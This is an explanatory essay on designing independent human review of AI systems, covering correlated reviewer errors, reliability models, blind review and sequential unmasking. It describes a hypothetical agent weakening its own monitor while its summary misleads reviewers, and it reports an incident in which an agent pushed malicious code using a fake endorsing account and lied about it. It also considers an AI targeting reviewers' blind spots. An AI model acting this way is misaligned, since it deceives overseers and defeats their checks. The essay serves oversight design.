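# Keeping Human Reviewers of AI Independent: Information Separation, Blind Review and Rotation

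## Layered human checks on AI and why they can fail together

Human oversight of AI means that people watch an AI system and step in when it is about to cause harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which an organisation gives particular people the job, trains them, and makes sure they understand enough to notice trouble and have the power to stop it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

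People check AI systems at several levels, from single actions to the release of a new model. A person may approve individual actions, for example when an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, running commands and using software) asks permission to delete a file. When a human or an AI proposes a code change, a programmer responsible for the software reads it and accepts or rejects it. Before a company releases a new model, testers measure what it can do, and someone judges whether they have interpreted the results correctly. Managers or a safety committee then weigh the results and decide whether to release the model. In all these settings, a reviewer is a person who decides whether an AI system's output, action or release may go ahead, and a reviewer's miss rate is the share of harmful items that he or she wrongly approves.

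Organisations rarely leave such decisions to one reviewer. Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital that uses AI to read head scans, for example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on each patient in real time. A developer tracks the system's accuracy over many patients and retrains it when accuracy drifts. A compliance officer reads patient reports and can order retraining if the system breaks the rules.

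Organisations layer checks because people miss things. Reviewers overlook wrong outputs, or notice them and intervene badly, and sometimes they add errors of their own. A second reader should catch part of what the first let through. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. Layered review can produce a similar illusion even when every reviewer is competent and has full authority to say no, because all of them may still be wrong about the same item.

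### Barriers, Swiss cheese and bow ties

Safety engineers call a check of this kind a barrier. The best-known picture of how barriers work together comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error. In the *British Medical Journal* in 2000, he compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. Every slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when the holes briefly line up and a hazard passes through all of them. Some holes come from the slips and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the work, and others from what Reason called latent conditions, which are decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers that may lie dormant for years.

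The bow-tie diagram, which oil, chemical and aviation companies use to map their defences, follows a similar logic. The knot in the middle represents the moment control is lost, such as when gas escapes from a pipe. Lines connect the knot to causes like corrosion on the left and consequences like fire on the right. On each line from a cause, the analyst draws the barriers that should prevent the leak, like inspections and a pressure-relief valve. On each line to a consequence, the analyst draws the barriers that should limit the damage, like gas detectors and shut-off valves.

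The Swiss cheese model and the bow tie diagram both show each barrier as a separate object, so readers can easily mistake the number of barriers for the strength of the defence. They may also assume that the holes never line up, or do so only by rare bad luck. But a gas detector and a shut-off valve are two boxes on a bow tie even if both draw their power from one cable. Similarly, a latent condition such as a bad manual or a round of budget cuts can open a hole at the same spot in several slices of the cheese. Reason did not claim that the holes are independent, and a careful analyst will mark on a bow tie what could weaken each barrier.

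### Common-cause failure

In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one event or condition disables several components that were meant to back one another up. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan suffered one on 11 March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site. Most of the generators and much of the switchgear that distributed their power were in basements, and the water disabled them together. A couple of air-cooled generators higher up stayed dry, but they were useless because their switchgear was under water. Only one generator, at Unit 6, kept supplying power, and three of the plant's reactors melted down.

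The number of generators mattered much less than their height above the sea and the equipment they shared. The generators that stayed dry had a different design and location from the others, but a shared component downstream cancelled the benefit of those differences.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to AI safety. Researchers used to look for a single technique that would make AI systems safe. Many now favour defence in depth, which means using several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it in describing their approach to safety. Dung and Mai show with a short calculation that the strategy depends on how correlated the failures are. They compare one technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures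 are independent, all ten techniques fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, all ten fail together with probability 0.1, which is ten times the failure probability of the single technique.

Dung and Mai assessed seven AI safety techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Examples include a developer's unwillingness to spend money or give up performance for safety, and a sudden jump in AI capability. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, though with notable variation.

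That conclusion rests on theoretical analysis; Dung and Mai did not measure how often techniques fail together. They also considered only methods of training and designing AI systems, leaving out monitoring and governance, where human reviewers mostly work. But the arithmetic applies equally to people, and so does Dung and Mai's practical point that a protection that fails in different conditions from the rest is often more useful than one that fails less often but in the same conditions. A group of reviewers can therefore gain more from an average reviewer who reads the raw evidence than from a better one who reads the same summary as everyone else.

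### Three signatures, one check

Two reviewers are independent if one missing an item doesn't change the probability that the other misses it too. Their failures are correlated if they miss the same items more often than they would if they were independent, and it takes very little for this to happen.

Suppose a company's AI agent writes much of its software. A separate program, the monitor, records the commands the agent runs and alerts staff when one looks dangerous. The agent proposes a change to the monitor and writes in the accompanying summary that the change reduces false alarms and passes every test. Company rules require three people to approve any change to the monitor: an engineer who maintains it, a security specialist, and the manager responsible for the agent. The change does reduce false alarms, but it also stops the monitor from alerting staff to one class of dangerous commands.

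Suppose each of the three reviewers misses one harmful change in ten (an invented figure). If their misses are independent, all three will approve one harmful change in a thousand.

The engineer might read the summary, open the parts of the code it highlights, find them sensible and approve. The security specialist might then read the same summary, see that the person who knows the code best has already approved, search quickly for the usual security mistakes, find none and approve too. The manager, who does not read code, would then see a clear summary and two approvals from people who do, and give the final approval within a minute.

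Three people signed, but only the engineer compared the summary's main claims with the code, and the engineer used the summary to decide where to look. The security specialist's search added a little protection. The manager's signature added none, since it depended on the other two and on the agent's own words. The chance that the harmful change gets through is therefore much closer to one in ten than to one in a thousand.

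Reviewers' mistakes are correlated partly because the reviewers see the same persuasive account or each other's verdicts. The company could remove much of this influence by withholding the agent's summary from some reviewers and not showing any reviewer the others' verdicts until that reviewer has decided.

Another part of the correlation would remain because some items are hard for everyone. This part is called shared difficulty. For example, if the alerts disappear only because of how the changed file interacts with an older file that the proposal does not touch, three people working separately could all overlook this for the same reason. Gaube and colleagues observe that catching an AI's errors depends partly on the overseer's ability and partly on how detectable the errors are. Reviewers differ in ability, but a well-hidden flaw is hard for all of them to detect unless some have other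 tools or evidence.

The checks can fail together even when the agent is not deceitful. An agent that has misjudged its own change will repeat the mistake in its summary and pass it on to all three approvers. Deception adds a risk that sea wall engineers never had to consider, since a tsunami does not adapt to the defences in front of it. An AI agent pursuing a goal may try one route after another until it finds one on which every check fails, so the failures do not have to coincide by chance.

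### A second opinion from the same agent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced AI models, came across this sort of behaviour in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was running a cyber-security exercise in which AI agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. It tested seven models in 122 runs. To see the most the models could do, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse.

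In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to press the project's human maintainer to accept it. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in a software developer's blog post (Willison, 2026), the agent created a second account "masquerading as another human user endorsing" the change. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

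The same agent controlled both accounts in the discussion, but anyone who glanced at it would have seen an author and a colleague vouching for the work. The endorsement was worthless as evidence about the code because the second account would have approved whatever the first one submitted.

NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, spotted the hidden malware and posted a public warning. The agent denied it from one account and supported the denial from the other. Although Demir was right and had the code in front of him, he told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He checked his suspicions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and stood by his warning. The project's creator eventually agreed with him and rejected the change.

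AISI rightly counts human review among the things that limited the damage, but this is limited comfort for anyone designing checks. Nobody had assigned Demir to review that code, so his review was the opposite of the deliberate oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Demir got his second opinion from a chatbot made by the same company as the agent he was arguing with. It helped him, but one success is not evidence that related models are independent checks on each other.

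AISI's own defences also had a latent condition. The institute had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and by its own account it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. General security monitoring raised the alarm after the fact; AISI had built nothing to monitor the evaluation as it ran. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected.

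The incident does not show how often a false endorsement would succeed. AISI saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, and some of the runs contained faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. It is also unclear how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Open-source projects accept comments from strangers, whereas a company can make sure that its three approvers are three employees. The more likely problem inside a company is a real colleague who bases their approval only on the agent's summary. That approval is sincere, but it is hardly better evidence about the code than the one from the false account.

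### What EU law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Its fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as identifying a person from a camera image of their face. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin to apply, an organisation may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses if it considers the requirement disproportionate. This exception is large because police and border authorities are among the most likely users of the technology.

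The Act does not define "separately", so two officers could look at a match one after the other, the second with the first officer's verdict on the screen, and both could say that they had verified it. The Act's preamble allows the person who operates the system to be one of the two, and it suggests that an automatic record of both verifications may be sufficient. Such a record would show that two people confirmed the match, but not that the second would have noticed the first one's mistake. The requirement applies only to biometric identification, so it does not cover the company with the three approvers.

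### Five designs for keeping reviewers independent

Five kinds of design aim to make several signatures amount to several judgements:

1. With separate information channels, evidence reaches different reviewers by different routes, such as the raw code, the activity logs or a fresh set of tests, so that they do not all depend on the AI's account of its own work.
2. In blind and parallel review, reviewers work separately from the same starting point, and each records a judgement before seeing anyone else's.
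3. Rotation and random assignment change who reviews what, so that reviewers do not settle into habits or loyalties and nobody can count on getting a particular reviewer.
4. A separated red team, whose members have the job of finding failures in an AI system or in the checks on it, answers to someone other than the developers whose work it attacks.
5. Limits on what the AI knows about its reviewers keep it from fitting its work, or its description of that work, to the people who will judge it.

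## How much protection is lost when reviewers share errors

The earlier estimate that three independent approvers would let through one in a thousand harmful changes came from multiplying their individual miss rates of 10%. The calculation requires only those individual rates, so it is tempting to use even when nobody has checked whether the reviewers miss the same items.

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses this multiplication to argue that an imperfect AI can make a laboratory safer. AI models had been judged unfit for laboratory work because they spotted fewer than 70% of the hazards in a benchmark. Radpour replies that such a model can still be a useful second check on a person. If a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 60%, together they miss 20% × 40% = 8%.

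But with those two miss rates, the share of hazards that both reviewers miss could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. If the AI catches every hazard that the human misses, none get through. If it misses all of them too, 20% get through and the AI has added nothing. The 8% figure is right only if the AI misses 40% of the hazards that the human misses, the same share as it misses overall. The result can even be worse than 20%, because a person who stops looking and relies entirely on the AI will miss 40%.

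Radpour acknowledges that the gain requires weakly correlated errors, and calls uncritical deference to a wrong AI the most dangerous case. Radpour expects the correlation to be low when the AI only advises, because a language model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision. That is a good reason to think an AI will catch what a tired person overlooks, but a weaker one when the person is alert and the hazard is hard to recognise. Radpour offers no measurement of how often a person and an AI miss the same hazard.

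### Some items are hard for everyone

Reviewers who have never met can still miss the same items. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a study for NASA, explains why. One proposal for making software very reliable, for uses such as flight control, was to have several teams write the same program separately and let the programs vote on each output. Engineers hoped the teams' mistakes would be unrelated.

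The model applies to reviewers with little change. Give each harmful item x a difficulty d(x), which is the share of reviewers in some pool who would miss it. Now pick two reviewers at random from the pool and let them work separately. On that one item their misses are independent, so both miss it with probability d(x) × d(x). To get the joint miss rate over all items, take the average of d². The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by exactly the variance, so:

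joint miss rate = (average miss rate)² + variance of difficulty

If the two reviewers come from different pools, such as engineers and security specialists, each pool has its own difficulty for each item. The same step then gives a more general formula:

joint miss rate = product of the two average miss rates + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive when items that are hard for one pool tend to be hard for the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this version to software that one AI writes and another checks.

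Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of harmful items are easy and each reviewer misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each reviewer misses 82% of them. Each reviewer's average miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10%, just as before. But two reviewers both miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.76% of harmful items, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The extra 5.76 percentage points equal the variance of the miss rate across items.

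Hard items make up only a tenth of the total but account for 82% of each reviewer's misses. An item that one reviewer has missed is therefore probably hard, and the second reviewer's chance of missing it rises from 10% to 67.6%.

Adding more reviewers from the same pool reduces misses slowly. A group of three misses 5.5% of harmful items, 55 times the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. A group of ten still misses 1.4%, more than two independent reviewers would. It would take 24 reviewers to get below 0.1%. Training reviewers on easy items also helps little. If they learned to catch every easy item, their individual miss rate would fall from 10% to 8.2%, but a pair would still miss 6.7%.

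Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent in this model only if every item is equally hard (leaving aside items that never come up). They thought this unlikely in most applications, and it is at least as unlikely for reviewers of AI. They also warned that a low failure rate does not show that failures are independent. In one of their examples, programs fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000. If their failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it would take seventeen programs. They made up the distribution of difficulty because no data existed, so the figure of seventeen is only an illustration.

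Their variance formula describes an average over reviewers from one pool. Two particular reviewers may overlook different things, and an organisation can try to make this happen. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. They found that different methods make joint failures rarer, and in theory can make them even rarer than if the programs failed independently.

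Suppose that one reviewer reads the code while another runs it in a test environment. Each again finds 10% of harmful items hard, but the items that are hard for one are easy for the other. Each reviewer still misses 10% on average, but they jointly miss only 0.36%, because the covariance is now negative. This is the best case, since real methods will usually have some hard items in common, but it shows how much more an organisation can gain from a reviewer with a different method than from another reviewer of the same kind.

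### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson ran the classic test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases.

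Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply about 127 such cases. The coincident-failure ratio, defined in the later section on measurement, is therefore about ten. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, which is about 100 standard deviations. Three or more programs failed together on 704 of these cases, and eight failed together on two of them.

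The faults suggest that the students found the same parts of the problem difficult. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed occurred at both universities. The student with the most experience of real-time systems wrote a program that shared several faults with other programs. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts had been hardest.

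Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing their result. They studied one problem and short programs of between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Writing a program also differs from reviewing one, so we can't assume that human reviewers of AI will jointly miss ten times as many items as independence predicts. But reviewers, like the programmers, can work separately, do good work, and still make mistakes in the same places.

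Knight and Leveson also raised the possibility that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If so, automated tests may filter out the easy-to-find flaws in an AI's work before human reviewers see it. A larger share of the remaining flaws will then be hard to find, and each reviewer's miss rate on earlier, unfiltered work will underestimate how often they miss flaws in the filtered work.

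### When one reviewer's miss affects the next

The Eckhardt–Lee model assumes that reviewers never communicate. It therefore leaves out transmitted influence, the correlation that arises when reviewers see the same persuasive account or each other's verdicts.

Nuclear engineers have long had a rough way to put numbers on such effects. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. An analyst chooses the level by considering, for instance, how close together the actions are in time and space.

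Let N be the probability that the second reviewer misses an item when nothing has influenced that reviewer. If the first reviewer has missed the item, THERP raises this probability to (1+19N)/20 for low dependence, (1+6N)/7 for moderate dependence and (1+N)/2 for high dependence. Each formula is a weighted average of N and certain failure, with weights on certain failure of 5%, about 14.3% and 50%, respectively.

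The table below shows the results for reviewers who each miss 10% on their own. The last column assumes that the third reviewer depends on the second just as the second depends on the first.

| Dependence | Next reviewer's miss probability after a miss | Two reviewers both miss | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.45% | 0.21% |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 2.3% | 0.52% |
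| High | 55% | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Even low dependence doubles the number of harmful items that get past all three reviewers, and high dependence multiplies it by thirty. The formulas also set a minimum for the second reviewer's miss probability, regardless of skill. Under high dependence, even an expert who misses only one item in a thousand when working alone will miss half of what the first reviewer missed. Money spent on better reviewers is therefore largely wasted if they rely on the verdicts they are supposed to check.

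These numbers depend on the weights, which rest on judgement. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the values had no documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have nevertheless used them unchanged for more than forty years. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, add that the levels leave gaps in the range of possible dependence, such as the one between 14.3% and 50%.

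Yang and Park have begun to estimate the weights from experiments in which students operated a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated weights ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. But each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two joint failures. The same student also performed both actions in each pair, so the estimates don't show how one person's mistake affects another person. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary, and at most it suggests that THERP's low and moderate levels are not obviously too pessimistic.

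In more recent guidance, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, asks analysts to model how the first failure changes the context of the next action. This seems a better starting point for AI oversight than choosing among five levels. If the first reviewer approves an AI's proposal, the next reviewer may have less time, feel less suspicious, or assume somebody has already read the code. An organisation can examine each of these effects separately and change some of them.

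An organisation cannot tell from the joint miss rate alone whether reviewers miss the same items because they influence each other or because those items are hard. With the easy and hard items above, the second reviewer's miss probability rose to 67.6% after the first reviewer missed, which is more than under THERP's high dependence, even though the reviewers had never communicated. To separate the two causes, the organisation would have to give similar items to reviewers who see the earlier verdict and to others who do not.

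### A simpler model from engineering

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which splits a component's failures into two parts. A fraction, beta, comes from causes that disable every similar component at once, and the rest are independent.

If beta is 10% for three reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful items, all three will miss 1% of harmful items because of common causes. Each reviewer also misses 9% independently, which adds 0.09³, or about 0.07%, to the joint miss rate. The total is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the 0.1% expected if all their errors were independent. Almost all of it comes from the common causes, so adding a fourth or fifth reviewer could not bring the joint miss rate below 1%.

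Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* explains that the model assumes a failed component either failed alone or failed with every other component in its group. The 27 student programs did not fit this assumption, since anywhere from two to eight of them failed together. The model is useful mainly because it has a single number that people can debate and try to measure. Rausand also lists the similarities that make components fail together, including shared staff, procedures, software and location. Any company could check its reviewers against that list in an afternoon.

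Equipment engineers have had trouble estimating beta, the share of failures that have a common cause. Earlier values in the oil and gas industry came mostly from expert judgement and nuclear plants. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. The standard handbook gave 5% to 7% for valves, detectors and similar safety equipment, but they suggested 11% to 20% based on the failures recorded. The results also varied a lot between installations. These figures don't directly measure shared errors among people. But if experts underestimated common failures by half or more for equipment that technicians test regularly, an organisation should be wary of assuming a low figure for its reviewers.

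### How many independent people a panel is worth

Some panels give numbers instead of approving or rejecting. For example, the members of a safety committee may each estimate the probability that a new model will help someone carry out a cyber-attack, and the chair may average the estimates. If there are n members and every pair of them has the same error correlation r, the average is as precise as the average of this many independent people:

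effective number of reviewers = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent errors divides the variance by n, because the errors partly cancel. They cancel less when they are correlated, which makes the variance of the average 1 + (n−1)r times as large as with independent errors.

If the correlation between reviewers' errors is r = 0.25, three reviewers are equivalent to two independent ones, ten to about three, and twenty to about three and a half. The equivalent number never exceeds four, because it approaches 1/r as the panel grows. A chair who wants a more precise estimate should therefore look for someone whose errors are less correlated with the other members' before adding another similar reviewer to a panel of twenty.

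The formula applies to averages of numerical judgements whose errors are about equally large. It does not give the chance that three people will all approve the same harmful item, so it cannot replace the Eckhardt–Lee calculation. It also leaves out any error that everyone makes every time. If every committee member is too optimistic by ten percentage points, the average will be off by the same amount, whatever the size of the committee.

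Correlated errors can also make agreement among reviewers less reassuring. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) analyze panels of AI advisers mathematically. They note that when advisers make similar errors, panels can be unanimously wrong more often than they would be if the errors were independent. Someone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell such a panel from one that is unanimously right. The paper also cites experiments in which people, alone and in small groups, often treated correlated signals as independent.

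Suppose that one AI proposal in twenty is harmful, that reviewers approve all the safe ones, and that three reviewers have approved a proposal. If their misses are independent, the chance that the proposal is harmful is about one in 19,000. With the earlier mix of easy and hard items, it is about one in 350. Three approvals are still good evidence that the proposal is safe, but much weaker evidence than they would seem to someone who assumed independent misses.

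### What blinding can and cannot remove

Hiding the AI's account and earlier verdicts from reviewers prevents either from influencing them, but reviewers can still make the same errors on cases they all find difficult. Combining the two sets of numbers above shows the practical effect.

In the earlier mix of easy and hard items, suppose the second reviewer can see that the first has approved, and this creates high dependence in THERP's sense on every item. The two then jointly miss 8.4% of harmful items. If hiding the first verdict removes all of that influence, the joint miss rate falls to 6.76%, which is a useful reduction but still far above the 1% that independence would give. If every item were equally hard, the same blinding would cut joint misses from 5.5% to 1%. The value of blinding therefore depends heavily on how uneven the difficulty is, which an organisation is unlikely to know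 before measuring it.

Lowering the joint miss rate further requires a second reviewer with different skills, methods or evidence. Suppose the company also gives this reviewer activity logs that the first reviewer lacks, and the logs reduce the second reviewer's miss rate on hard items from 82% to 30%. The joint miss rate then falls from 6.76% to 2.5%, even though the first reviewer's miss rate is unchanged.

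A shared AI assistant can cause both kinds of correlation. If all three reviewers ask the same assistant to point out risks, its suggestions influence all three, and they may all neglect any risks it misses. Ghanem notes that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. Buying the assistants from different vendors only partly solves this, because vendors train their models on overlapping public data. Ghanem recommends adding tools of another kind, such as programs that check code against fixed rules. These programs do not share a language model's blind spots, at least for the faults they cover.

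Ghanem cites two 2026 preprints that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial common failure. Ghanem also hypothesizes that related models fail together when one builds a system, another defends it and a third attacks it, but nobody has directly measured this.

All of these calculations assume that the mix of items stays the same, but an AI that adapts to its reviewers can change it. In the example, hard items were 10% of the total. If an AI pursuing a harmful goal learned which proposals its reviewers find hard and made only those, each reviewer would miss 82% of them, and 55% would get past all three. The reviewers' misses would then be statistically independent, because every item would be equally hard. Independence is therefore not enough for safety, and reviewers must also be good at catching the items the AI actually submits.

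The table below matches each source of correlation to the designs that address it.

| Source of correlation | Kind | Design that addresses it | Does blinding remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard items | Shared difficulty | Reviewers with different skills, methods or evidence, through separate information channels; a separated red team | No |
| The AI's account | Transmitted influence | Separate information channels, so that some reviewers start from raw code, logs or fresh tests | Yes, if reviewers record a judgement before reading the account |
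| Colleagues' verdicts | Transmitted influence | Blind and parallel review | Yes, if no reviewer learns the verdicts in some other way |
| A common AI assistant | Both | Different kinds of tool for different reviewers; at least one reviewer who works without the assistant | Only for judgements that reviewers record before consulting it |
| Common training | Shared difficulty | Reviewers from other fields or organisations; a separated red team | No |
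| An AI that adapts to its reviewers | The AI seeks out items that all reviewers find hard, or tailors its account to them | Limits on what the AI knows about its reviewers; random assignment | No, although it blunts a tailored account |

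## Separating reviewers from the AI's account of its own work

All three people who approved the change to the monitor relied on the agent's summary. With separate information channels, at least one of them would have formed a view of the work before reading the summary. Separating these channels is harder than it sounds, because the AI's account also reaches reviewers by routes other than the summary at the top of a proposal.

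### Finding the channels and controlling their order

A company would start by listing every route by which evidence about the work reaches a reviewer, then mark the ones that the AI writes, filters or selects. For the monitor, the list might look like this:

| Channel | What the agent controls | When the first reviewer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's original request | Nothing | At the start |
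| The code change | The code, including names and comments | At the start, with comments removed |
| Log of the agent's commands | Nothing, if another program keeps the log where the agent cannot edit it | At the start |
| Results of tests that staff wrote earlier | Nothing, if the agent cannot edit the tests | At the start |
| Results of tests that the agent wrote | What to test and what to leave out | After recording a judgement |
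| An AI-written digest of the log | Selection and wording, if the same or a similar model writes it | After recording a judgement |
| The agent's summary and its answers to questions | Everything | After recording a judgement |

An AI can also influence reviewers in easily overlooked ways, by choosing which items they review and which questions they answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini made both choices. It split difficult questions into smaller ones and passed those it was least sure about to people. This helped with some kinds of question, but not at all with the ones about deception. The smaller questions covered the surface content of a conversation, such as its gardening advice, but never whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. On the deception items, the model's confidence was also no better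 than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If a company lets an AI decide what people review, the AI can influence every reviewer, even if they all then read raw records.

Next, the company gives the raw records to at least one reviewer, most obviously the security specialist. The specialist could run the old and new versions of the monitor on the same set of dangerous commands and compare the alerts. If the set included the class of commands that the new version ignores, the comparison would reveal the missing alerts, whatever was in the summary. Logs can run to thousands of lines, so the specialist also needs search tools, preferably plain filters that do not generate summaries.

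The specialist then records a verdict, a level of confidence, the main reason and the evidence examined, in a system that prevents later edits. The company releases the agent's account only after this record is made. The specialist may change the verdict after reading the account, but the log keeps both versions and the reason for the change. Whoever arbitrates a disagreement can see which approvals came only after the specialist had read the account. Over many items, the log also shows how often specialists changed a correct objection to an approval after reading it.

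### Linear sequential unmasking

This order of work comes from forensic science. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI matched a blurred fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. The US Justice Department's Inspector General later found that the examiners had noticed a real resemblance and then, influenced by Mayfield's clear prints, began to see details in the blurred print that were not there.

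Linear sequential unmasking, which the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, is meant to prevent such reasoning from the suspect back to the evidence. The examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene alone and writes down its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. The examiner may still revise the first description, within limits, but must record the revision. In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the approach to expert decisions in general. They advised ordering information so that the most relevant, most objective and least biasing material comes first. By that standard, a reviewer would see the command log first, then the agent's comments in the code, then its summary.

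Someone has to withhold information from reviewers until they are due to see it. In the forensic version, a case manager reads the whole file, talks to the police and gives the examiner information in a set order. The examiner can then compare fingerprints without knowing that a suspect has confessed, even if others in the laboratory know. In AI oversight, a case manager would receive the agent's proposal, remove the agent's account of its work, send reviewers the raw records, collect their first judgements and then release the rest. The case manager should be neither a reviewer nor responsible for the agent. A program could do the routine part, provided the agent cannot change the program's settings.

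A case manager is also a shared point of failure for the reviewers, like the switchgear at Fukushima. If the manager withholds an important log by mistake, none of the reviewers will have it. Written release rules reduce this risk, and so does a list of withheld items from which reviewers can request what they need.

The forensic analogy is also weaker because a suspect's fingerprint misleads an examiner by accident, whereas an AI trained on human approval may learn to write accounts that people find convincing, whether or not they are accurate. This makes the order of release more important, but it also means that we cannot judge from forensic experience how well the procedure would work with such an AI.

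### Separate judgements compared with advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests how much accuracy people gain by judging separately from an AI. In the usual arrangement, AI-as-advisor, a person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. The paper compares this with a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

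The comparison covered ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Every task had two possible answers. People diagnosed skin cancer, looked for lesions in colonoscopies, spotted deepfake videos and false headlines, classified online reviews, and predicted whether offenders would be arrested again. The separated design was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

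Using tiebreakers did better mainly because people are reluctant to take good advice. When the AI was right and the person had first given a different answer, people advised by the AI switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. Tiebreakers, who had not seen the AI's answer, agreed with it in 71% of cases.

When the AI was wrong, the ranking reversed, and the separated design was 11.89 points less accurate than AI-as-advisor and 17.19 points less accurate than people with no AI. If a person had the right answer and the AI the wrong one, tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer in 47% of cases, whereas advised people kept their right answer in 80%. The tiebreakers sided with the AI's mistakes more than half the time, even though nobody had persuaded them, because the cases that misled the AI were hard for people too.

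The separated design did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was right, the separated design was 10.4 points better than AI-as-advisor. If the gaps between the two designs stayed the same for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, the separated design would do better overall whenever the AI was right in more than about 53% of cases.

Berger and colleagues simulated the separated design by pairing judgements that people had already made without AI, so nobody worked in the design itself. A real tiebreaker would know that the first two judges had disagreed, and might look harder or try to guess which of them was the AI.

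The comparison is also little help in deciding when to release an AI's account. In at least two of the datasets, on deepfakes and rearrests, the advised people recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's, which is close to linear sequential unmasking. The 80% figure is therefore encouraging for that procedure, since it suggests that people who have formed a correct judgement mostly keep it when an AI contradicts them.

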